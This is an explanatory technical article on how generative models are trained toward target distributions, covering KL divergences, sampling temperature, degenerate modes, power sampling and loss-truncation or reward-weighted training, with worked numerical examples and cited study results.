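# Alternatives to plain likelihood as the training target of generative models

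## What does likelihood training aim at, and why change the aim?

A generative model represents a probability distribution over possible outputs, such as sentences, programs or images, and produces new outputs by drawing at random from that distribution. Developers usually fit such a model by likelihood training, which adjusts its parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to make the training examples as probable as possible. Whatever is common in the training set then becomes likely in the output. This aim is sensible when the training examples resemble what users want. Often they don't, and since at least 2015 researchers have proposed ways to change which outputs the model makes likely while keeping the convenience of likelihood training.

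### The data as the target

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which work on tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. A text of a hundred tokens can take about 10^470 forms, by the estimate of Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, so no model could store a probability for each. A language model instead computes the probability of every possible next token given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text x is the product:

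Q(x) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · Q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Text is generated in the same order. The software draws the first token, appends it to the text, draws the second from the model's distribution given that text, and repeats.

The likelihood of a training set is the product of Q(x) over its examples. In practice, developers minimise the cross-entropy, which is the negative of the average logarithm of Q(x). If the model gives an example probability 0.5, that example adds 0.69 nats to the sum before averaging, and an example with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms).

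To see where this leads, write P for the distribution of the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q is from P, and is zero only when the two are equal:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

= − Σ P(x) log Q(x) + Σ P(x) log P(x)

= cross-entropy of the model on the data − entropy of the data

Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising KL(P, Q). *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also holds for supervised fine-tuning, which continues likelihood training on chosen prompts and answers. The data distribution is therefore the target distribution, the one that training would reach if the model could fit it perfectly.

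Taken literally, the data distribution P is the training set, and a model that fit it perfectly would produce only the training examples. Networks avoid this because they share parameters across similar contexts, so a pattern from one context carries over to contexts that never occurred in training. Ideally, Q ends up near the wider population of texts from which the training set came. But even a perfect match to that population would only make probable outputs "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it. If 30% of the texts in some context repeat a popular misconception, the ideal likelihood-trained model repeats it 30% of the time.

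### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric. Forward KL, KL(P, Q), averages over outputs from the target, while reverse KL, KL(Q, P), averages over outputs from the model. Suppose the target assigns probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to three outputs, the last of which is close to nonsense, and only two models are available.

| Model | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
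| Broad | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |

The broad model scores better under forward KL, although 30% of its outputs are nonsense. The narrow model gives a probability of only 0.01 to an output that makes up 39% of the target, and that term alone adds 1.43 nats to its divergence. Reverse KL reverses the ranking. Overproducing nonsense now adds 1.02 nats to the broad model's divergence, while underproducing the second output barely changes the narrow model's, because reverse KL weights each output by the model's own probability. This is why forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

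*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact version of the second tendency. If the target is a mixture of non-overlapping components and the model can represent only one of them, the model's reverse KL is minus the logarithm of that component's weight. For a component with weight 0.6, this is 0.51 nats, whether the remaining 0.4 is one component or fifty. Reverse KL is therefore lowest when the model picks the heaviest component, and it includes no separate penalty for missing the others.

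If the model can match the target exactly, the choice of divergence doesn't matter, since both are then zero. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, made this point and argued that reverse KL still better describes what people want from a generator. People judge a model by whether its samples are plausible, which means averaging over Q. Reverse KL is hard to use in practice because it requires the value of P(x) for the model's own outputs, and nobody knows the probability of a new sentence under all human writing. Likelihood training needs only samples from P, which the training set provides.

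Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", avoids the obstacle because the teacher's probabilities are available. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that forward KL tends to spread the student's probability more widely than the teacher's, while reverse KL tends to narrow it. The paper's analysis also predicts that reverse KL stops narrowing when the gap between the two models grows too large, but its experiments with large language models showed no such reversal on average. These tendencies may not carry over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that the choice of penalty there changes the target itself as well as the divergence, and that a forward-KL penalty may cover no more than a reverse one.

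### Two complaints about the target

One complaint is that the training data contain outputs nobody wants. Public code includes bugs, and GitHub is known to host malicious programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained their model on code from GitHub and ran its programs in a sealed environment partly for that reason. Unwanted outputs need not be errors. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found that conversation models tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, because that reply is common in the data and fits nearly every question.

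The other complaint is that a model of limited capacity, when it has to cover everything, can give too much probability to gibberish. Language models turn internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, whose values are always above zero, so every string of tokens keeps some probability. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *MIXCE* that likelihood training pushes against this only weakly. The loss is an average over real data, and gibberish affects it only by taking probability away from real text. If a model is perfect except for wasting 3% of its probability on implausible tokens at each step, the fault adds 0.03 nats per token to its loss. Yet Aboulalaâ calculates that over 500 tokens such a model is almost certain to produce at least one implausible token, since 0.97 to the power 500 is less than one in a million. The 3% is illustrative, not measured. Many odd tokens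 do no harm, but some do, because the model conditions everything that follows on them. Huszár notes that it then has to continue from a beginning unlike any in its training data.

The two complaints call for different remedies. Zhang and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and capacity, likelihood training gets arbitrarily close to P, so better models should produce less nonsense. But they also reproduce unwanted data more faithfully. Clean data don't guarantee true output either. Aboulalaâ cites a theorem by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match observed frequencies, must state falsehoods at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training corpus.

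### Temperature, the usual adjustment

Developers often deal with both problems after training, by changing how they sample. The simplest method is to choose a temperature T, raise each next-token probability to the power 1/T, and rescale the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lowering T below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and as T approaches 0 the model always picks the most likely token. Raising T above 1 flattens the distribution.

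*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) shows samples from a small news model at four sampling temperatures. At T = 2 the sentences were ungrammatical. At T = 1 they were grammatical but often made little sense, and at T = 0.7 they were both readable and varied. At T = 0 the model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

Several groups trained text generators adversarially, against a second network that tries to tell generated text from real text, and reported better samples. A later experiment compared such models with a likelihood-trained model on a synthetic task where the true distribution was known. The best adversarial model scored 6.91 on sample quality (lower is better) and the likelihood-trained model scored 9.40, but lowering the likelihood model's sampling temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50. The adversarial models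 had gained quality by giving up variety, which a lower temperature can do without retraining. A new training target therefore has to beat likelihood training at its best temperature, on both quality and variety.

### Measuring reliability and diversity

Reliability is the probability that a single sampled output is acceptable. Where an automatic check exists, such as running a program against tests, researchers report it as pass@1. The related measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n = 200 samples per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging this quantity over problems:

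pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the 200 are all wrong.

Pass@1 and pass@100 can differ widely. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both, while one that solves every problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 above 99%. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. At large k, pass@k measures coverage, meaning how many problems the model can solve given many attempts. It doesn't measure variety among solutions to the same problem, because one correct solution counts as much as ten different ones.

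Diversity is how widely the model spreads its probability over different acceptable outputs, and it is harder to measure. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is the standard summary of spread. It is zero when one output has all the probability and log k when k outputs are equally likely. For text, a measure that is easier to compute is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) credits this measure to Li and colleagues. It depends on the length of the text, and some studies correct for that. A more serious problem is that random gibberish scores very well on both measures. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) therefore measures the share of outputs that are valid and differ in meaning from one another.

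Precision and recall compare a generator with a target distribution. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that the target could have produced, and recall is the share of the target's probability that falls on outputs the model can produce. Because the softmax gives every output some probability, a language model's recall would always be 100% under this definition. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a version that compares amounts of probability. With P as the target, Q as the model and λ as an adjustable strictness, precision is Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)) and recall is Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ). A high λ reveals outputs that the model overproduces, and a low λ reveals outputs that it neglects.

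For programming tasks, Verine and colleagues use pass@1 as precision and pass@100 minus pass@1 as recall. This recall measure is awkward because a model that is always right would score zero. In their experiments, lowering the temperature raised precision in all but one setting, always with a loss of recall. Raising the temperature increased recall little or not at all on realistic tasks, and raising it further destroyed recall. This is probably because few next tokens are acceptable. In programming problems, fewer than 0.1% of the tokens in the vocabulary accounted for 90% of a strong model's probability, so flattening the distribution mostly raises the probability of unacceptable tokens.

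### Five outputs, three of them valid

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) has an example small enough to check by hand. A base model, the model before the training step in question, can give five answers to a prompt. An automatic check, called a verifier, accepts the first three and rejects the last two. The table compares the base model with three distributions that could replace it.

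| Distribution | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ (invalid) | y₅ (invalid) | Reliability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.57 |
| Base model at T = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.48 |
| Invalid answers removed | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Only y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Removing the invalid answers and doubling the probabilities of the valid ones gives what Dymetman calls the filtered model. It produces only valid answers and keeps their proportions, so y₂ is still 2.2 times as likely as y₁. Entropy falls by a third, from 1.57 to 1.05 nats, even though no valid answer is lost. Of the original 1.57 nats, 0.69 came from uncertainty about whether the answer would be valid and 0.35 from variety among the invalid ones. The entropy among the valid answers alone is 1.05 nats both before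 and after filtering.

Entropy can therefore fall without a loss of useful diversity. The model that always answers y₁ has lost two valid answers, yet it has the same pass@k as the filtered model, 100% at every k. A measure of diversity among correct outputs would distinguish the two. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) applies this idea to real models, measuring diversity over all outputs and over only the correct ones. Lowering the temperature makes the base model less reliable in this example, because its two most likely answers are both wrong.

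The example makes two favorable assumptions. Its verifier never errs, and its five numbers can take any values, whereas a neural network may be unable to represent the filtered distribution.

### Where the aim can change

Starting from plain likelihood training, developers can step in at four places:

- The data: drop or down-weight some examples and train on the rest as before. Without y₄ and y₅ in the training set, ordinary likelihood training aims at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.
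- The loss: keep the examples but replace the logarithm, or scale each example's contribution by the probability that the model already gives it.
- A condition: label the examples "good" or "bad", train on all of them, and ask for "good" when sampling, if need be with the effect of the label exaggerated.
- The target: write down the desired distribution in terms of the base model and a verifier or other score, then train the model towards it.

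## Is the most likely output a good output?

Sampling at temperature zero is a low-compute way to search for a language model's mode, the output with the highest probability. The mode of a well-trained model is often empty, repetitive or bland. Part of the reason is arithmetic that would apply even to a model that fit its data perfectly.

### The likelihood trap

The problem showed up early in machine translation, because translation software traditionally looks for the mode. It uses beam search, which builds several candidate translations in parallel, extends each one token at a time, and keeps only the most probable few. Beam search can miss the mode, but Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that always finds it. Every added token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so their program could abandon any partial translation already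 less probable than the best complete one found so far.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find the mode, a model's most probable translation, for 2,169 English sentences translated into German. The mode was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and almost always empty for those longer than 40 tokens. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation out of 100, the modes scored 2.1 and the beam search outputs scored 30.3. Beam search with ten candidates failed to find the mode for 57.7% of the sentences, and its translations were good largely because of these failures.

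In open-ended text, likely outputs fail differently, often by repeating themselves. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) used OpenAI's GPT-2 Large to continue the opening lines of web pages. It measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. Human continuations had a perplexity of 12.38, and beam search continuations had 1.48. About 29% of the beam search texts ended in a repeating loop, against 0.3% of the human ones. Each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next, which keeps the loop going. Plain sampling had a perplexity of 22.73, so human text was less probable than beam search output but more probable than the model's own random samples.

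In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations by a GPT-2 model, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they named the likelihood trap. For a prompt about an American football team, a continuation with log-probability −74 reads like ordinary sports reporting, while one at −14 soon starts copying the prompt. The turning point is only an average, and the share of the model's samples above it was less than 0.5% for one prompt but nearly half for some others.

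### A bad mode without a bad model

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model can have a bad mode if its training data contain a little noise of the wrong kind. If so, these results may not be evidence that the models were badly trained.

Suppose that 1% of the answers in a data set are blank, and that the other 99% are spread evenly over 10,000 good answers. A perfect model gives the blank answer a probability of 0.01 and each good answer a probability of 0.000099. The blank answer is then about 100 times as likely as any single good answer. Searching for the most likely answer therefore always returns a blank, even though 99% of samples from the model are good answers.

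More generally, let a fraction ε of the data be spread evenly over m bad outputs, and the rest over N good ones. Each bad output is more probable than each good one when

ε / m > (1 − ε) / N, that is, when ε > m / (N + m).

The amount of noise needed to make a bad output the most likely one depends on how many good outputs there are. Yoshida and colleagues compare two tasks with ten possible bad outputs each. If a short sentence has 20 acceptable translations, more than a third of the data must be noise. If a scientific paper has 2^100 acceptable abstracts, a noise rate of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough, which is lower than the rate in any data set.

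This explains why the problem is worst for long sentences. The number of good translations grows roughly exponentially with length, so the probability of an empty translation would have to fall exponentially to keep it from being the most likely output. Yoshida and colleagues found that, in a Chinese–English translation model, this probability did fall as sentences got longer, but far too slowly. The same effect helps explain bland output, because "I don't know" is a single string while the informative replies to a question share their probability among thousands of wordings.

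Other kinds of noise leave the mode better than a typical sample. If each word in a large set of good 100-word stories is misspelled with probability 1/10, a perfect model of this data produces ten misspellings per story on average, and only about one story in 38,000 has none (0.9 to the power 100). Yet the mode has no misspellings, since each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Searching for the mode therefore avoids errors that take many different forms, but it can return a specific bad output that keeps recurring in the data, which sampling would usually avoid.

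The argument shows that a good model can have a bad mode, but not that real models are free of error. The early results suggest that model quality matters as well. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, a stronger translation system had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences, half the rate of their main model. The loops in GPT-2's output are also hard to explain by the data alone, because the probability of repetition rose for nearly every phrase that Holtzman and colleagues tried, including randomly chosen ones. More fundamentally, they suspected that good writing regularly departs from the most predictable next word because people avoid stating the obvious.

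### The mode among outputs of the right kind

If a few bad outputs sit on top of many good ones, one remedy is to rule out the bad ones and search again. Yoshida and colleagues call this attribute-conditional search. They choose an attribute A of the output, such as its length, and look for

argmax over y of Q(y | x, A(y) = a),

the most probable output y for input x among those with the wanted value a. When the output itself determines the attribute, conditioning amounts to deleting every output that lacks it and rescaling the rest, just as the filtered model in the five-answer example deletes invalid answers.

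They first ran an exact search for the ordinary mode in five models, including LLaMA-7B, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (fine-tuned LLaMA-7B) | 16% |
| Guanaco (fine-tuned LLaMA-7B) | 7.7% |

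Fine-tuning on complete answers made empty modes much rarer, but other bad modes remained. LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". The kinds of prompts that had empty modes fit the arithmetic. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a single fact, while those for which the fine-tuned models had an empty mode were generally open-ended.

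For the translation and story models, fixing the length was enough. Here are the most probable translations of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, for several lengths:

| Length in tokens | Log-probability | Most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| any | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

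The empty translation is the most probable output, but its probability is only 0.04%, so sampling from this model would produce it about once in 2,700 attempts. The 12-token translation is about a fifth as probable and perfectly good. Yoshida and colleagues report that the most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent once the length allowed a full sentence, and that fixing the length exposed no new kind of failure. Stahlberg and Byrne had already found a hint of this. On the sentences where their search finished in time, the most probable translation with the same length as the human one scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly better than beam search at 37.0. But the length has to be closely constrained, because when they required only that a translation be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still far too short.

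Exact search at a fixed length is expensive, and Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens. It also can't stop a model from repeating its prompt. For longer outputs and other attributes they used beam search with a classifier, a small network that estimates from a partial output whether the finished one will have the attribute. By Bayes' rule, the score of a partial output becomes

log Q(x₁ … x_t) + log P(a | x₁ … x_t),

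where the classifier supplies the second term. They tried this on the original LLaMA-7B, with "rated as good by a separate scoring model" as the attribute. Human raters preferred the result to ordinary beam search for 55% of prompts and preferred ordinary beam search for 30.5%. That attribute rewards quality in general, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing degenerate outputs. Another way to supply the condition is to train the model on labelled examples with control tokens, which removes the need for a separate classifier.

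### Typical rather than most likely

A different response is to look for an output with an ordinary probability instead of the most probable one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But nobody expects to see all heads, because there are more than 10^28 sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails.

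In information theory, the information content of an outcome x is −log Q(x), and its average over the model's own samples is the entropy. For the coin, the entropy is 67.3 nats per 100 tosses. A sequence with 60 heads has exactly that information content, while a sequence of all heads has only 51.1 nats. Outcomes with an information content close to the entropy are called typical, and for long sequences they make up nearly all of the probability.

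*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the idea to each word. It hypothesizes that every word of natural-sounding text has information content close to the entropy of the next-word distribution at that point. The sampling method ranks the possible next tokens by how close their information content is to that entropy, keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, and samples from those. In *On the Typicality of Musical Sequences*, Bjare and Lattner (2022) found that the notes of human-made melodies also tend to have information content close to the entropy.

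This can exclude the most likely token. Suppose one token has probability 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each. The entropy is 1.75 nats. The likely token carries 0.92 nats and each of the others 2.30, which is closer. With a share of 60%, the method keeps the six and drops the favorite. That may be sensible in a story, where the obvious word is often dull, but it is risky when the obvious word is the correct one. (Typical in this sense doesn't mean familiar or conventional, which is what the word means in research on the preferences of human raters.)

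### Raising whole sequences to a power

For problems with a right answer, researchers have mostly gone the other way and favored likely outputs more strongly, without going all the way to the mode. The power distribution does this for complete sequences:

π_α(x) = Q(x)^α / Σ Q(x′)^α, with α > 1 and the sum over all sequences x′.

The power distribution equals the original model at α = 1 and approaches the mode as α grows. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues show that, among all distributions with a given entropy, it has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the model. In that sense, it gains the most likelihood for the diversity it gives up.

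Sampling from the power distribution looks like sampling at temperature 1/α, but temperature rescales the probabilities at each token, while the power distribution rescales them once, over whole sequences. In a two-token example from the same paper, the first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the second token is c (80%) or d (20%). After B, c and d are equally likely.

| Sequence | Model | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Power distribution, α = 2 |
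|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| A d | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| B d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Token-level temperature leaves A and B equally likely at any setting, because they start out equal. The power distribution gives A a probability of 0.58, because A leads to the most likely complete sequence. In general, the power distribution weights a token by raising the probability of each of its continuations to a power and then summing the results, whereas temperature sums the probabilities first and then applies the power. The power distribution therefore favors tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

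Early results were discouraging, at least for open-ended writing. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues sampled from the power distribution of GPT-2, excluding outputs beyond the turning point of the likelihood trap. Crowdworkers rated the resulting text lower than text from every token-level method at similar diversity.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, revived the idea for mathematics, programming and science questions. Nobody can compute the sum over all sequences, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything after it. It then replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

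min { 1, [Q(x′)^α / Q(x)^α] · [q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)] },

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. It does this ten times before adding the next block. Given enough repetitions, the procedure would sample exactly from the power distribution. At these settings, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows the percentage of problems that two models solved with a single answer, at α = 4. The comparison is with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates answers and training raises the probability of those that score well. The GRPO training here used mathematics problems.

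| Model | Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

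Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, with no training and no verifier. However, sampling at low temperature alone achieved 19 of the 25 points that Qwen gained on mathematics. GRPO also made Phi worse at programming, so the very large gap between the two methods there is due in large part to a weak baseline.

### What the 2026 studies found

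Much of the later work made the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial answers in parallel, and matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark while running 7 to 40 times faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting and cuts the delay more than tenfold. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain decision points, and they concentrate the computation there.

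Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) conclude in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers don't reach the power distribution at realistic budgets. The log-probabilities of two long answers can differ by tens or hundreds of nats, so the samplers select the more probable one almost regardless of α. In effect, they search for likely answers. Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with a cruder rule that writes 16 answers in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the cruder rule scored 70.0%, Power-SMC 70.6% and low temperature alone 63.1%.

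They also trained models to match the power distribution directly, by minimising the reverse KL divergence to it. After this training, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B produced only very short outputs. A short answer multiplies fewer probabilities together, so matching the target accurately brings back the bias that produced empty translations. The earlier samplers avoided this bias only because they were inaccurate. The instruction-tuned version, which had already learned how long an answer should be, improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4% on mathematics, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on science questions. A third model gained less from this training than from Power-SMC. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), which trains towards the same target by distillation, had better results. Sampling with 16 candidates raised the untrained model's score by 12.4 points, and a single answer from the trained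 model achieved 11.6 points of that gain.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues applied Karan and Du's method to three newer base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). The method raised scores on the same mathematics benchmark by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but reinforcement learning still scored about ten points higher. It brought no consistent gain on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Favoring likely sequences helps only when the correct answers are the likely ones, and that depends on the model and the task, as *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) notes.

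The evidence on diversity is also mixed. Karan and Du found that power sampling had a higher pass@k than the base model at small k and matched it at large k, while GRPO's pass@k levelled off early. In the replication by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, power sampling solved 400 of 500 problems with eight attempts per problem, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. Talwar and colleagues, whose trained model follows the target more closely, found that pass@k generally fell as α increased. However, a mild α of 1.5 raised pass@k at large k, apparently by raising the probability of solutions that the model could produce but rarely did.

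Pass@k can also hide a loss in majority-vote accuracy. Suppose three different lines of reasoning lead to the right answer with probability 0.2 each, and a single wrong one has probability 0.3. The right answer wins a majority vote among many samples. At α = 4, the wrong line takes over 60% of the probability and wins instead. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested for this effect by drawing eight answers per problem and weighting the votes as the power distribution would. Accuracy was lower than with equal votes in seven of nine settings. In the worst case it dropped from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% of a single random answer. With only eight candidates, the most probable one tends to take most of the weight, so this is a harsher test than voting among new samples from the power distribution. In one setting they examined closely, the average probability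 of a correct answer rose from 43% to 46%, but its average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13 points to minus 7.

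## What happens when some training examples are dropped or weighted?

Dropping or weighting training examples changes what the model learns, whereas better sampling can only draw on outputs the trained model already makes likely. The effect of dropping or weighting on the target distribution can be stated exactly.

### The weighted target

Give every possible example x a weight w(x) of zero or more, and multiply its log-probability by that weight during training. Averaged over the data distribution P, the training objective becomes

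Σ P(x) w(x) log Q(x) = Z · Σ P_w(x) log Q(x),

where P_w(x) = P(x) w(x) / Z and Z = Σ P(x) w(x).

Z doesn't depend on the model, so maximising this objective is the same as ordinary likelihood training on data drawn from P_w. The new target is P(x)w(x), normalised. Filtering is the case where w is 1 for the examples developers keep and 0 for the rest.

Suppose again that 30% of the texts in some context repeat a popular misconception. If each of those texts gets a weight of one tenth, the misconception's share of the target falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4.1%. A perfect filter preserves the variety of the good outputs, as in the five-answer example. But weights can't make a model produce something that never occurs in P, because zero times any weight is zero.

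Real filters make mistakes. If 30% of the texts contain the misconception, a filter that removes 90% of those and 10% of the others leaves a misconception rate of about 4.5%. The target keeps its variety if the good texts removed are a random tenth, but if they are all the texts in one dialect, the target loses that dialect, and no measure of reliability will reveal the loss.

A good filter may also leave a bad answer as the mode. In the earlier example, 1% of the answers were blank and the rest were spread over 10,000 good ones. A filter that removes 90% of the blanks still leaves a blank answer about ten times as likely as any particular good one.

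### The cost in data

Uneven weights make a data set less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average with the same precision. For independent values with variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)², while an ordinary average of n values has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

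If ten of 100 examples have weight 10 and the other ninety have weight 1, the effective sample size is 190² / 1,090, or about 33, because the ten carry more than half of the total weight. With one example of weight 100 and ninety-nine of weight 1, it falls to 3.9. For a filter, the effective sample size is the number of examples that remain.

The formula is only a rough guide here because it describes simple averages, while a neural network also learns grammar and other shared patterns from examples with low weights. It still shows the risk of extreme weights, which make the model depend on a few examples that it may memorise.

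### Dropping examples with a high loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, used the model's own loss to identify bad training examples. Their main task was writing headlines for news articles. They read 300 headlines from the training data and found that 35% contained facts missing from the model's input text, such as the day of the week. A model trained on these headlines learns to invent facts. The headlines with added facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and made up more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40.

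Loss truncation starts with ordinary training, because early losses are a poor guide to an example's quality. The program then records the losses of the last 10,000 examples and sets a threshold that a chosen fraction c of them exceed. It skips every example above the threshold and keeps updating the threshold as training continues. The weights are still 0 and 1, but they depend on the current model, so the target changes during training.

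Kang and Hashimoto skipped 60% of the examples. They measured quality with human ratings and diversity with a statistical test, both on scales where higher is better.

| Training | Sampling | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | Unrestricted | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Loss truncation | Unrestricted | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Plain likelihood | Likeliest tokens, up to 90% of the probability | 0.67 | 0.65 |
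| Plain likelihood | 100 likeliest tokens | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Plain likelihood | Beam search | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Loss truncation | Random choice among the likeliest 10% of samples | 0.92 | 0.12 |

Loss truncation raised quality by 12 points and lowered diversity by 10. Restricting the ordinary model to its most likely tokens, those covering 90% of the probability, raised quality by only 9 points and lowered diversity by 33. This is good evidence that changing the training data can work better than changing the sampling, although the comparison didn't include lower temperatures. The version of loss truncation that also selected likely samples scored 3.79 for factual accuracy. The human headlines scored 3.63, but they often contain facts from outside the source text.

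Kang and Hashimoto also give a theoretical argument. Forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a single training example, however worthless. They would rather minimise the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| and can never exceed 1. A few bad examples change it only slightly. They prove that if P_c is the data distribution after removing any share c of the data, then

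TV(P, Q)² ≤ ½ KL(P_c, Q) + 2c + c².

Likelihood training on the remaining data therefore limits the model's total variation distance from the original data. However, the last two terms add up to 1.56 at c = 0.6, and a bound above 1 always holds. The bound is informative only when c is below about 0.41, so only the experiment supports skipping 60% of the headlines.

The method also depends on bad examples having a high loss. In the example with blank answers, a blank has a loss of 4.6 nats and each good answer 9.2. Loss truncation would drop only good answers, and at c = 0.5 it would raise the share of blanks from 1% to 2%. It can remove errors that take many different forms, but it keeps stock replies such as "I don't know". It also tends to drop correct examples that are unusual.

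### Weighting by reward

If people or a program can score the examples, the scores can determine the weights. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each example's log-probability by its reward, or by an increasing function of the reward. If the weight is the reward itself, the target is P(x)r(x), normalised. Huang and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that rescales the rewards to between 0 and 1, accepts each output with a probability equal to its reward, and trains on the accepted outputs.

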